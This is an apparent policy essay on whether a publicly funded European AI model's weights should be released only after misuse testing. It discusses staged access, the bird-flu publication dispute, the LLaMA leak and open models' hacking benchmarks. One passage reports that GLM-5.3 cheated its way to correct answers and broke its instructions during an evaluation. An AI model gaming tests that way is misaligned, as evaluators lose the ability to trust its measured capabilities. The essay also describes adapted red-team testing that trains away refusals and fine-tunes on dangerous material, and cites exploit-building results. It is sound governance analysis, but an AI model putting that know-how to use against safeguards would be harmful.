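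Anthropic would benefit if its open competitors had to pass expensive tests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies. That suspicion is fair for Anthropic but less convincing for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its weights and recommends a similar procedure. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets it out for Z.AI and Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety and governance.

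*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which independent experts finished in September, is harder to classify on this question. The contributors include Yoshua Bengio, the former Commission vice-president Margrethe Vestager and three of Seger's co-authors. They warn of biological and cyber attacks that use AI, which is the main worry behind a release condition. But their central theme is guaranteed access to frontier AI, mostly foreign, because a successful European frontier project would be extremely expensive. Accepting all of this does not commit a reader to any particular rule on weights. Not all of the contributors endorse the whole document.

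People who care mostly about openness also have a reason to accept testing before release. The Centre for Future Generations wants the EU to buy more from European open-weight developers, but warns that without better defences a single misuse incident could discredit openness altogether. If that incident involved an untested model that the Commission had funded, the next funding call would probably not ask for open weights.

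### How the procedure would work

The project and its funder would first agree on danger levels, before the main training run. A consortium that has just used a year of supercomputer time on a model will be tempted to accept any score. Tse and colleagues use "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings that call for more safeguards. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice already set such limits in advance, and according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, their safety frameworks must also name the triggers for an evaluation.

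The levels should be stricter for an open model than for a closed one with the same abilities, because nobody can monitor the open model's users or cut them off. Tse and colleagues propose an overall judgement based on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do and how well society could cope. This is sensible but leaves a lot of room for argument. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the lack of consistent criteria across developers as an unsolved problem. A funder could at least apply the same criteria to all of its own projects.

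It also has to decide which models need the test. If the condition applies only to models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk, EUROPA might avoid it by training a mixture-of-experts model just under 10^25 FLOP. Amodei's "sufficiently capable" criterion would cover such a model if it proved capable enough, but a consortium can't know that when it signs the grant. A practical compromise would be to give every large model a short screening test and fully evaluate only those that do well on it.

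The project then adapts the model as a capable misuser could and tests the result. The testers should train away the model's refusals, fine-tune it on dangerous material, connect it to useful tools and then measure what it can do. Counting the finished assistant's refusals would reveal little about an open model, because misusers can remove them. OpenAI did a version of this adapted testing before it released its gpt-oss models in 2025, though the reliability of such results is disputed. Seger and her co-authors had already argued that outside testers need fine-tuning access before release.

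Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and groups with about the same resources as the model's developer. They note that these groups interact. An ordinary user doesn't need to know how to remove safeguards if a professional team has already done it and posted the result. Testers therefore have to imitate the strongest group, even if the funder is mostly worried about the weakest. They also have to test everything the project plans to publish, including the base model and any checkpoints.

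The next step is to compare the model with what people can already get. Suppose that biology students without laboratory experience solve 30% of a set of virology problems with a search engine, and 50% with the best open-weight model already available. Publishing an adapted version of EUROPA would add little to what they can do if it raised their score to 52%, but a lot if it raised it to 75%. The increase to 75% would matter even if a closed model did equally well, because the company running that model can watch for suspicious requests.

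The comparison also helps decide how much testing is reasonable. Tse and colleagues would give the most intensive evaluation to open models that beat the best closed ones, and a simplified one to models well below the frontier. If EUROPA performs about as well as Mistral's Large 4, it would probably need an evaluation in the lighter half of that range, with extra attention to any area where it did unusually well.

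Outsiders then check the work, with full access to the weights. Seger and her co-authors warned that a developer left to choose its own assessors may pick friendly ones. Özcan and colleagues point to the "safety case", a method that the UK's AI Security Institute has developed for AI. The developer states precisely what it believes to be safe, lists the evidence and explains why its conclusion follows, so that reviewers can challenge a specific step. Özcan and colleagues also want specialists in biology or chemistry involved throughout, rather than consulted once.

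Specialists won't always agree. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the US National Academies and one from the RAND Corporation. Both organisations concluded that AI could not yet make a biological weapon without a lot of human expertise. But the National Academies looked mainly at specialised design tools and saw little urgency, whereas RAND looked at general language models and thought they were quickly approaching expert level. A funder that had consulted only one report would have come away with a very different view of how soon it needed to act than if it had consulted the other.

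In the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI, the release decision after testing depends on the model's zone. The developer releases a green-zone model with open weights, gives a yellow-zone model a restricted or gradual release, and withholds a red-zone model while working on it. If the developer adds safeguards, the testers repeat the relevant tests.

Z.AI says it followed roughly this order with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Vetted security partners tried the model in controlled settings, then the company widened access, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The procedure can therefore end with published weights, at least when the company running it wants to publish.

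Finally, the funder publishes its reasons. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls for developers to document the reasoning behind a release and have it validated. For a public project, the document could give the danger levels, the scores, the reviewers' names and any dissent, while omitting details that would help an attacker. Taxpayers would then know why they could or couldn't download a model they had paid for.

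Anthropic has promised something similar for its own models. In September 2026, it committed to giving outside evaluators desks and laptops inside the company, and the freedom to publish what they find (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). Constantin adds that much of what Amodei was asking for had been EU law for a year.

### The bird-flu papers of 2011 and 2012

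Biologists have already argued about whether publicly funded researchers may publish dangerous findings. In 2011, two laboratories made versions of the H5N1 bird-flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it very rarely passed between people.

Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam gave the H5N1 virus a few mutations and then passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread without contact. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison put a mutated H5N1 surface protein on a virus from the 2009 swine-flu pandemic. Both groups wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic and which mutations health agencies should watch for. The US National Institutes of Health helped pay for both projects.

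Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government asked a panel of outside experts, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, to review them. In December 2011, the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. It had no power to block publication, but the journals waited. In January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which lasted a year.

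The board's advice proved hard to follow because flu laboratories and health agencies in affected countries had good reason to see the details, and nobody had a working system for sharing them with only those groups. In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that publishing both papers in full, after a delay, would be better.

At the end of March, the board considered revised versions and changed its mind. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. The members who voted in favour thought the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and they had heard more about the benefits for monitoring the virus. Fouchier had also made it clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

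The Dutch government had meanwhile argued that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his manuscript to an American journal, because EU export controls cover some technical knowledge about dangerous pathogens. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. Erasmus then challenged the requirement in court.

In September 2013, a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. EU law exempts basic scientific research from these controls, but the court held that the exemption did not cover this work, partly because the researchers had a practical aim. An appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015, reasoning that Erasmus already had its licence and so had nothing left to gain from the case. The dispute therefore never settled whether European scientists need permission to publish such results.

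### What research funders can restrict now

American funders responded mainly by reviewing risky work before they paid for it. A March 2012 policy required federal agencies to look for dangerous experiments among the projects they funded. In October 2014, the government paused funding for work that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review of proposals involving potential pandemic pathogens.

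A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious) until a new policy was ready. The White House science office had 120 days to write it and missed the deadline. Under the order, which is still the starting point for American funders in 2026, an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

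Horizon Europe has its own review, which the Commission could use for AI models without changing the law. Applicants fill in an ethics self-assessment, which has a section on AI, and a security self-assessment, which covers possible misuse of the results. If the answers raise concerns, experts examine the proposal before the Commission signs the grant. The Commission can then make the project appoint a security adviser, limit some results to named recipients or classify them. It can also refuse funding. Later, it can carry out checks and end the grant if the grant holders break the terms.

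The Commission could make release conditional by naming the weights in a security recommendation, and the project would then need written approval to publish them. But the experts see a proposal, perhaps a year before the model exists, and have to guess what the model will be able to do. It would therefore be better for the recommendation to name a test and a result that lifts the restriction than to declare the weights sensitive permanently. The Commission would also need to put this condition into Digital Europe grants such as OpenEuroLLM's.

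### How far the comparison holds

The bird-flu case resembles the release of a large open model. Public money paid for the work, publication was irreversible, and the people who needed the results for defence wanted the same details a potential attacker would want. The review also came much too late. By the time the board gave its advice, both groups had finished their experiments, and Fouchier had described his results months earlier at a conference in Malta. A consortium that first thinks about misuse when it is about to upload the weights would be in the same position.

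But the argument for a check is stronger for weights than it was for the papers, because weights are a working tool rather than a description. Somebody who read Fouchier's methods still needed the virus, a secure laboratory and years of practice to repeat them. A model can supply some of the skill that a paper leaves out, because a user can ask it what went wrong and try again. The user still needs a laboratory for biology, but in hacking the model may be able to carry out much of the attack by itself.

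Weights are also easier to test than manuscripts, because evaluators can give a model to volunteers and measure how much it helps them. The advisory board had to imagine what a terrorist might do with two manuscripts, and its members disagreed. Test results may be imperfect, but they are better than a vote among people who have read the same text.

However, mistakenly withholding a model's weights would hurt far more people than the original advice on H5N1 did. The journals could have removed a few pages of methods and left most readers with everything they wanted. Developers have no equally dependable way to remove one dangerous ability from a finished model. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have undone some attempts by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. If EUROPA failed its test in biology, the hospitals, schools and small companies that wanted it for other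 work would also have to wait.

### Would the gate ever open?

Opponents can fairly object that a temporary hold may become permanent. Officials have a reason to keep asking for more tests, because they will be blamed if someone uses a model they approved in an attack, but nobody will identify the companies that didn't start or the research that didn't happen because of a delay. The history of pathogen rules gives this objection some support, since a pause meant to last 60 days lasted a year and the 2014 funding pause lasted more than three.

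This history also includes reversals. The bird-flu papers appeared in full within about six months of the advice to cut them. After the funding pause ended, the US health department approved new experiments by Kawaoka and Fouchier. In each case, though, well-known scientists and two famous journals were pushing for a decision. A university consortium whose model is going out of date might not get the same attention.

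Most supporters of an evaluation don't intend it to block a model's release permanently. The Centre for Future Generations wants reviewers to judge whether a model is safe to release "under current conditions", or what further safeguards it would need. Those conditions change, particularly because other developers catch up. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models were between 5 and 22 months behind the best closed ones. If a European project had to withhold a model today, people could probably download something similar within two years. Publishing the withheld model would then add little risk, and the reviewers would have little reason to refuse.

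That argument depends on other developers releasing models without the same check. Amodei wants testing to be global, and thinks even China might agree to some of it because biological weapons threaten China too. If testing became global, there might be no comparable open model, and a model that failed could stay closed for much longer. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may eventually become too capable to release openly in any safe form, which would leave most of the world without them. The objection is partly correct for those models, though Özcan and colleagues think that withholding them may be the safest course and that better ways to trace misuse could later allow more models to be released.

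The objection to requiring an evaluation is less convincing for a project like EUROPA, where the main danger is delay, which a funder can limit in the grant itself. The grant could set a deadline for the evaluation, require written reasons for a refusal and schedule a new decision every six months. Releasing the weights automatically when reviewers miss the deadline would go too far, because the release could not be undone. A missed deadline could instead send the case to a named senior official, who would have to approve the release or publish a reason for refusing it.

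## The case for staged access or closed weights

Several researchers think people can get most of the benefit of a powerful model without having its weights, or can at least wait for them. Their proposals are gated downloads, staged access (first for evaluators, then for vetted researchers, and finally for everyone), and closed public models. A closed public model stays permanently on servers that a public body controls. People can use it and scientists can study it closely, but nobody outside that body receives the weights.

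### Lending the model out

Most of the theory comes from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which points out that weights are both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer can let people use the model without letting them copy the weights. Some laboratories already do something similar with DNA. They check customers' orders for anything dangerous and print the sequences themselves, without giving customers the printer.

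Publishing only part of a model is a poor substitute for staged access or closed weights. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Shevlane notes that the chatbot was unusable without this code, but users who found a replacement online had a fully working version.

Solaiman includes staged release as a separate level on her scale from closed to open. She warns that proper research on a model's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists staged release among its safety measures for general-purpose AI, with the developer offering an API first and publishing the weights later if it is confident that the systemic risk is minimal. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public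 Goods* (2026) suggests releasing research papers first, then an API, then weights.

Özcan and colleagues favour letting only researchers with credentials download frontier models that are useful to science but too risky for open release, as UK Biobank does with its medical data. For everyone else, they suggest sandboxes, which let people experiment with a model without access to its weights.

Closed public models appear mostly in plans for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, estimate that one would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. It would start by open-sourcing its models. If later models were too risky to open-source, it would license their weights to qualified firms in return for funding. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own servers and sell access to them. *Computing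 Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that such an institution might publish a model's weights after more capable models had overtaken it, which would amount to a very slow staged release.

Other plans focus more on guaranteed access. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes giving companies in member countries cheap, guaranteed use of jointly developed models. AMC Insights (2026), a publication at Uppsala University, calls for a similar partnership because Europe's best cyber capability comes from a private company and a foreign government can revoke access to it.

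### Doing research without the weights

How much scientists would lose depends on what the host lets them do.

| Task | Ordinary API | Hosted research access | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model's answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune it | Sometimes | With the host's approval | Yes |
| Read and change its internal activations | No | Within the host's limits | Yes |
| Keep the same version indefinitely | No | Only if the host keeps it | Yes |
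| Repeat its training | No | No | Not without data and code |

To fine-tune a hosted model, a researcher sends training examples to the host, which can inspect them before running the training on its own computers. This works well for improving the model's Latvian, but it is awkward for a safety researcher studying how easily fine-tuning removes refusals, because a cautious host would turn down that kind of request.

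Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. Researchers record them to work out how a model reaches an answer, then change some of them to see whether the answer changes. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a way to do this remotely. The researcher writes the experiment as a program and sends it to a server already running the model, and the server returns the results. This would also help with an open model of EUROPA's size, which few university groups could run themselves.

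So far, NDIF offers this only for open-weight models, though its developers urge companies to adopt the method for closed ones. A host with secret weights would have to decide how much detail to return, because detailed results could help someone rebuild the model. Even ordinary APIs reveal some information about the models behind them. Solaiman mentions that outsiders used a testing tool to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind OpenAI's API. Shevlane suggests that researchers could submit an automated analysis for the host to run, or that the host could give deeper access to people it trusts.

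Tse and colleagues point out that parts of interpretability and alignment research still need the weights themselves. This work may not need the newest weights, however. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argues that an API is enough for developing evaluations and adversarial tests, and that researchers who study a model's inner workings can often use an older model. A closed public project could therefore meet much of the remaining demand for weights by publishing those of its previous generation of models.

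A closed project could publish its training data and code and withhold only the finished weights. Scientists would then learn more about the training than they can from many open-weight releases, but any organisation with a large enough supercomputer could also use the data and code to build its own copy of the model.

Losing permanent access to a model is the hardest drawback to make up for. If the host retires the model, nobody can check the published findings about it. A funder could require the host to keep every version used in published research, though somebody would have to pay for the machines.

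### GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-documented staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's own account of it. OpenAI feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, so in February it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

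In May, OpenAI also published sample texts from all four versions so that others could practise detecting such text. Four outside groups studied the model under special agreements. For example, Cornell University looked at how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use the model.

OpenAI found little sign of misuse. People on public forums had discussed misusing the model, but they showed limited technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The company admitted that it could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

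OpenAI reported no leak during its staged release of GPT-2, but a comparable model still became public before the release was complete. A student at the Technical University of Munich and a group of students at Brown University independently replicated GPT-2. The Munich student decided against publishing after talking to other researchers. The Brown group published its model in August, partly to prove that it was possible, about three months before OpenAI released its largest version. Students could not replicate a model that needs a year on a supercomputer, but a company could still undermine a staged release by publishing a comparable model.

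GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so its staged release provides little evidence about whether staging prevents serious harm. Its practical lessons are more useful. Each partnership took extensive negotiation, so Solaiman and colleagues suggest vetting researchers once and then giving them several models on the same terms, as some genetic databases do. They also warn that every extra partner makes a leak more likely.

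Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access. The smaller versions were worse at everything, not only at dangerous tasks, and OpenAI could not control them once people had downloaded them.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a set of four language models with up to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry whom it approved case by case. The licence allowed only non-commercial research, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

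Within days, somebody had posted a download link on the anonymous forum 4chan. Meta acknowledged that people had tried to get round its approval process, but defended the strategy. It also had GitHub take down at least one copy, but this did not remove the others. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution called this the worst possible position. The public still had little access, but any malicious user who looked for the model could find it.

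US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta that June to ask how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered an API or a sandbox instead.

If many people hold the weights, one careless or defiant person can end the restricted stage by leaking them. The early leak of Stable Diffusion's weights shows that this risk is real. A staged release is therefore much more likely to hold if vetted researchers work on the developer's servers and only a few evaluators, in secure facilities, handle the files. Of the current proposals, Özcan and colleagues' plan to let credentialed researchers download the weights looks the most vulnerable to leaks. It would hold recipients to security standards, as medical databases do, but far more people probably want a free frontier model than want other people's medical records.

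### Which proposals fit the rules

Each proposal must comply with both the AI Act and the terms of the grant. The table's column on open-source exemptions applies only to models without systemic risk.

| Proposal | Open-source exemptions | Horizon Europe's standard terms | A call that requires open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Only from the public stage | Compatible | Compatible if the public stage meets the deadline |
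| Gated download after an identity check | Available | Compatible | Probably compatible |
| Gated download for researchers only | Not available | Compatible | Not compatible |
| Closed public model | Not available | Compatible | Not compatible |

Horizon Europe's standard terms are easy to satisfy because they only recommend open access to models. A hosted research service would also meet the duty to tell an article's readers how to access what they need to check it.

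The European Commission lets a provider check recipients' identities without losing the AI Act's open-source exemptions, but a provider that limits the model to research or bars recipients from passing the weights on does lose them. Below the systemic-risk threshold, a provider must therefore choose between the exemptions and access controls that might work. Above the threshold there are no exemptions to lose, so the provider has no reason under the Act to allow redistribution. This means access controls can be strictest for the models that most need them, unless the funder insists on an open licence.

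Staged access mainly raises a question of timing. The general duty to make results public "as soon as feasible" allows a delay for a good reason, but a fixed delivery date may not. Cineca's notice for the contest that EUROPA won requires open weights without naming a date, so the consortium could probably release the model in stages. The grant's end date is a bigger practical problem, because large projects tend to finish their best model shortly before it. If the public stage comes six months later, the project may have no staff left to run the servers, vet researchers or decide whether to publish. A funder that wants staged release has to include the stages in the grant's timetable and budget.

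Staged release also does not postpone the risk assessment that the AI Act requires for a systemic-risk model, and offering an API to outsiders may already place the model on the market. Evidence from the early stages can supplement the provider's evaluation but cannot replace it.

A publicly funded model with closed weights would need a different kind of funding call from the one EUROPA answered. The Commission came close to writing one in the call that apparently funded OpenEuroLLM, where it wanted a European body to license the model to European users for security reasons. ERRIN's *Making available a high performing open-source European foundation model for fine-tuning*, a copy of the call text, names the EU's AI-on-Demand platform and a possible new consortium of member states as candidates for this role. Either could run a hosted service instead of releasing the weights, if it had the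 computing capacity.

### Who gets in

Critics of vetting say that it favours well-connected institutions, and recent experience supports them. All four of OpenAI's GPT-2 partners were American. In 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies, and The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that European authorities had very little insight into it. OpenAI did let the Commission use a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. A small university in Bulgaria has little chance of getting access if even the EU's own regulator has to ask for it.

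The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) estimates that defenders have about six months between the arrival of a frontier capability and an open equivalent. It argues that this head start helps only if early access reaches organisations that could not already afford it. A hospital gains nothing from staged release if it first hears about a new hacking tool on the day criminals can download it.

One remedy is to have someone other than the developer decide who gets access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral board to decide who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing their access over an unflattering report. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would have regulators run the access tiers and sort users by purpose, such as learning or frontier research, which should help people without a famous employer.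 The paper describes earlier proposals as leaving developers to make decisions about their own models, which is a little unfair to Shevlane, who suggested a shared hub where experts would set access by common standards for many developers. Such a hub would also suit universities that cannot afford to run their own service.

European funders have a head start in managing access to models because EuroHPC already takes applications for supercomputer time from research groups in many countries. It could let the same groups apply for access to a hosted model, with published criteria and a right of appeal. This would be fairer than a company choosing its partners privately, although institutions that are good at writing applications would still have an advantage.

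The remedy helps small companies and schools less, because they want to use a model on their own terms rather than study it. Shevlane replies that publishing weights does not necessarily spread power. It lets people use the technology as they like but gives them no say over how others use it, and some tools mostly help the already powerful. For example, an employee can't use an AI surveillance system to monitor the boss. He is right about surveillance, but the argument is weaker for translation or programming, where a ten-person firm gains independence from having its own copy.

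A closed public model also lets one institution decide who may use it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that, in the worst case, centralised control could let an oppressive or illegitimate government monopolise the technology. Hosting the model on European servers would protect European users from another order like the one the US government gave Anthropic in June 2026, but it would not protect them from a bad decision in Brussels. The institution could limit that danger by promising to publish each model's weights once comparable weights were freely available elsewhere. But the wait could be long if China introduces tiered rules for open-weight models, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports it may.

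## How much risk one more open model adds

Supporters of immediate release and supporters of a prior evaluation disagree partly about how much risk one more open model adds. A consortium that publishes its model's weights gives criminals a tool, but criminals can already download many others. If the new model adds almost nothing to what they have, requiring an evaluation before release makes hospitals and small companies wait for the model without improving safety.

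### Where the test comes from

The risk that one more open model adds is usually called marginal risk. It is the harm that the release makes possible beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for assessing it, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the procedure's six steps.

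Suppose someone fears that a new model will help criminals break into hospital networks. The analyst first specifies that threat, then looks at how often such break-ins happen without open models and what defences hospitals already have. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that publishing the weights would increase the risk, asks how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and finally writes down the assumptions and uncertainties.

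Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to published work on misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found too little research to say how much risk open models added. They also found that researchers who seemed to disagree had often worked on different steps. For example, one might show that a model explains how to grow a virus, while another points out that textbooks do too, and both could be right.

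The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took a similar approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024). An important part of its analysis was whether a policy aimed at open models would work better than one aimed at the risk more broadly. NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models without restricting them. According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency thought that quantifying marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even with perfect forecasts of performance. It also admitted that it had little insight into future models. Its recommendation was therefore based on the evidence available in 2024, and open-weight models have since become much better at hacking.

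### Open-weight models in late 2026

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. According to *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on national security, at least seven Chinese developers now release capable open-weight models. The strongest model overall is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The strongest American model is Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December. The strongest European model is Mistral's Large 4, which trails several of the Chinese models.

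*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index. Epoch AI calculated an average lag on its own general index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) makes a similar comparison for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

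| Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General index, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| General index, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Average of the leaders | 4 months |
| Hacking index, October 2026 (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Hacking tasks and simulated attacks, summer 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |

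AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking seems to have narrowed. These figures may slightly understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an older comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not. Companies also have unreleased models that may have reached the same scores earlier.

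The lag of open models behind closed ones is the time defenders have to prepare. For a European project, the more important comparison is usually with other open-weight models, because its own model would add to those already available.

### What the hacking tests show

The evidence on hacking is fairly good because evaluators can let a model attack a practice target and see how far it gets. UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 model this way in July for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The target was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack.

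GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June, reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3 reached step 17 and completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best American closed models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker. The result is therefore stronger evidence of danger to small, poorly protected organisations than to a well-run bank.

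The two institutes also used ExploitBench, in which a model is given a known bug in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and must build the most powerful attack it can. An attack fully succeeds if it lets the attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the 41 bugs, while the best closed models achieved it for 20 on average.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 changed the risk from open models in August. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete attacks by itself. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives scores from two tests. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. A difference of six could easily be chance. On the second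 test, which had 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4%, Mythos Preview at 6% and GLM-5.2 at none.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question, but Barry also ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at hacking. Fasano and colleagues cite a similar assessment from CAISI, which does not sell models.

Epoch AI's researchers ran a test closer to a real crime. Mozilla publishes security fixes for Firefox before all users receive them, so an attacker can study a fix to work out what was broken. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 such fixes, and it produced working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, each for about $1,000 in computing. Opening a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on a victim's computer.

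High scores still need checking, because an evaluator who looks only at the answers could credit a model with skills it doesn't have. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multistage attacks but broke its instructions in a separate evaluation, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026).

There is much less evidence of actual harm. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This suggests that an open model may have been used, but open-source agent programs can also run on closed models. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published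 the weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is somewhat reassuring, but a month is a short time, and misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to trace, according to IISD's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Defenders use these models too. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week and a hospital can't. An estimate of marginal risk should include both points.

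### Biology

Measurements of how much open models add to biological risk are much weaker. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested how the model responds to sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models tested, but less often than other Chinese models. But CAISI did not score accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer counted as much as a detailed right one.

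CAISI's general science results are more useful for judging marginal risk. On a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%, a difference within the margin of error. People can already download a model with nearly as much textbook knowledge as the best closed ones, so another open model would add little such knowledge. But handling a virus in a laboratory takes practical skill, and exam questions don't show how much a model helps with that.

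Bengio and colleagues also found that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools had potential for misuse. These tools include specialised design programs, so the figure is weak evidence of how much risk a general language model would add. It does suggest that some of the tools a would-be attacker might want already exist. A language model that taught beginners to use them could add more risk than its own knowledge of biology would suggest.

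### Behind, level or ahead

A simple formula helps to show when a release condition is worth having:

added harm ≈ h × T

A release condition can prevent at most about h × T of harm, where h is the extra harm per month that the new model makes possible compared with the best model people can already download, and T is the number of months until someone else would have released an equally capable one. After T months, attackers have the other model. Nobody can put a reliable number on h, but its rough size depends on how capable the publicly funded model is compared with the models people can already download.

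If the model is behind the best downloadable one, h is close to zero. A criminal who wanted help with hacking would choose GLM-5.3 instead. EUROPA would probably be in this position if it arrived in 2027 at about the level of Large 4. A long evaluation would then delay legitimate users and do little to hinder misuse. The funder would only need a short test to confirm that the model was behind in each dangerous area.

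That test should compare models that run on similar hardware. A small European model could be far behind the largest models, which need a server, and still be better at hacking than any other model that runs on a home computer. That lead might not last long, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year.

When the new model is level with the best one, h is small but harder to dismiss. Price can matter even if ability is the same. AISI estimates that one full attempt at its simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which does not get as far. A European model as good as GLM-5.2 at V4-Pro's price would let an attacker make nearly 40 attempts for the cost of one with GLM-5.2. Two models with equal average scores can also differ a lot in a particular area. A release condition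 is useful here mainly because it makes someone look for the area where the new model is ahead.

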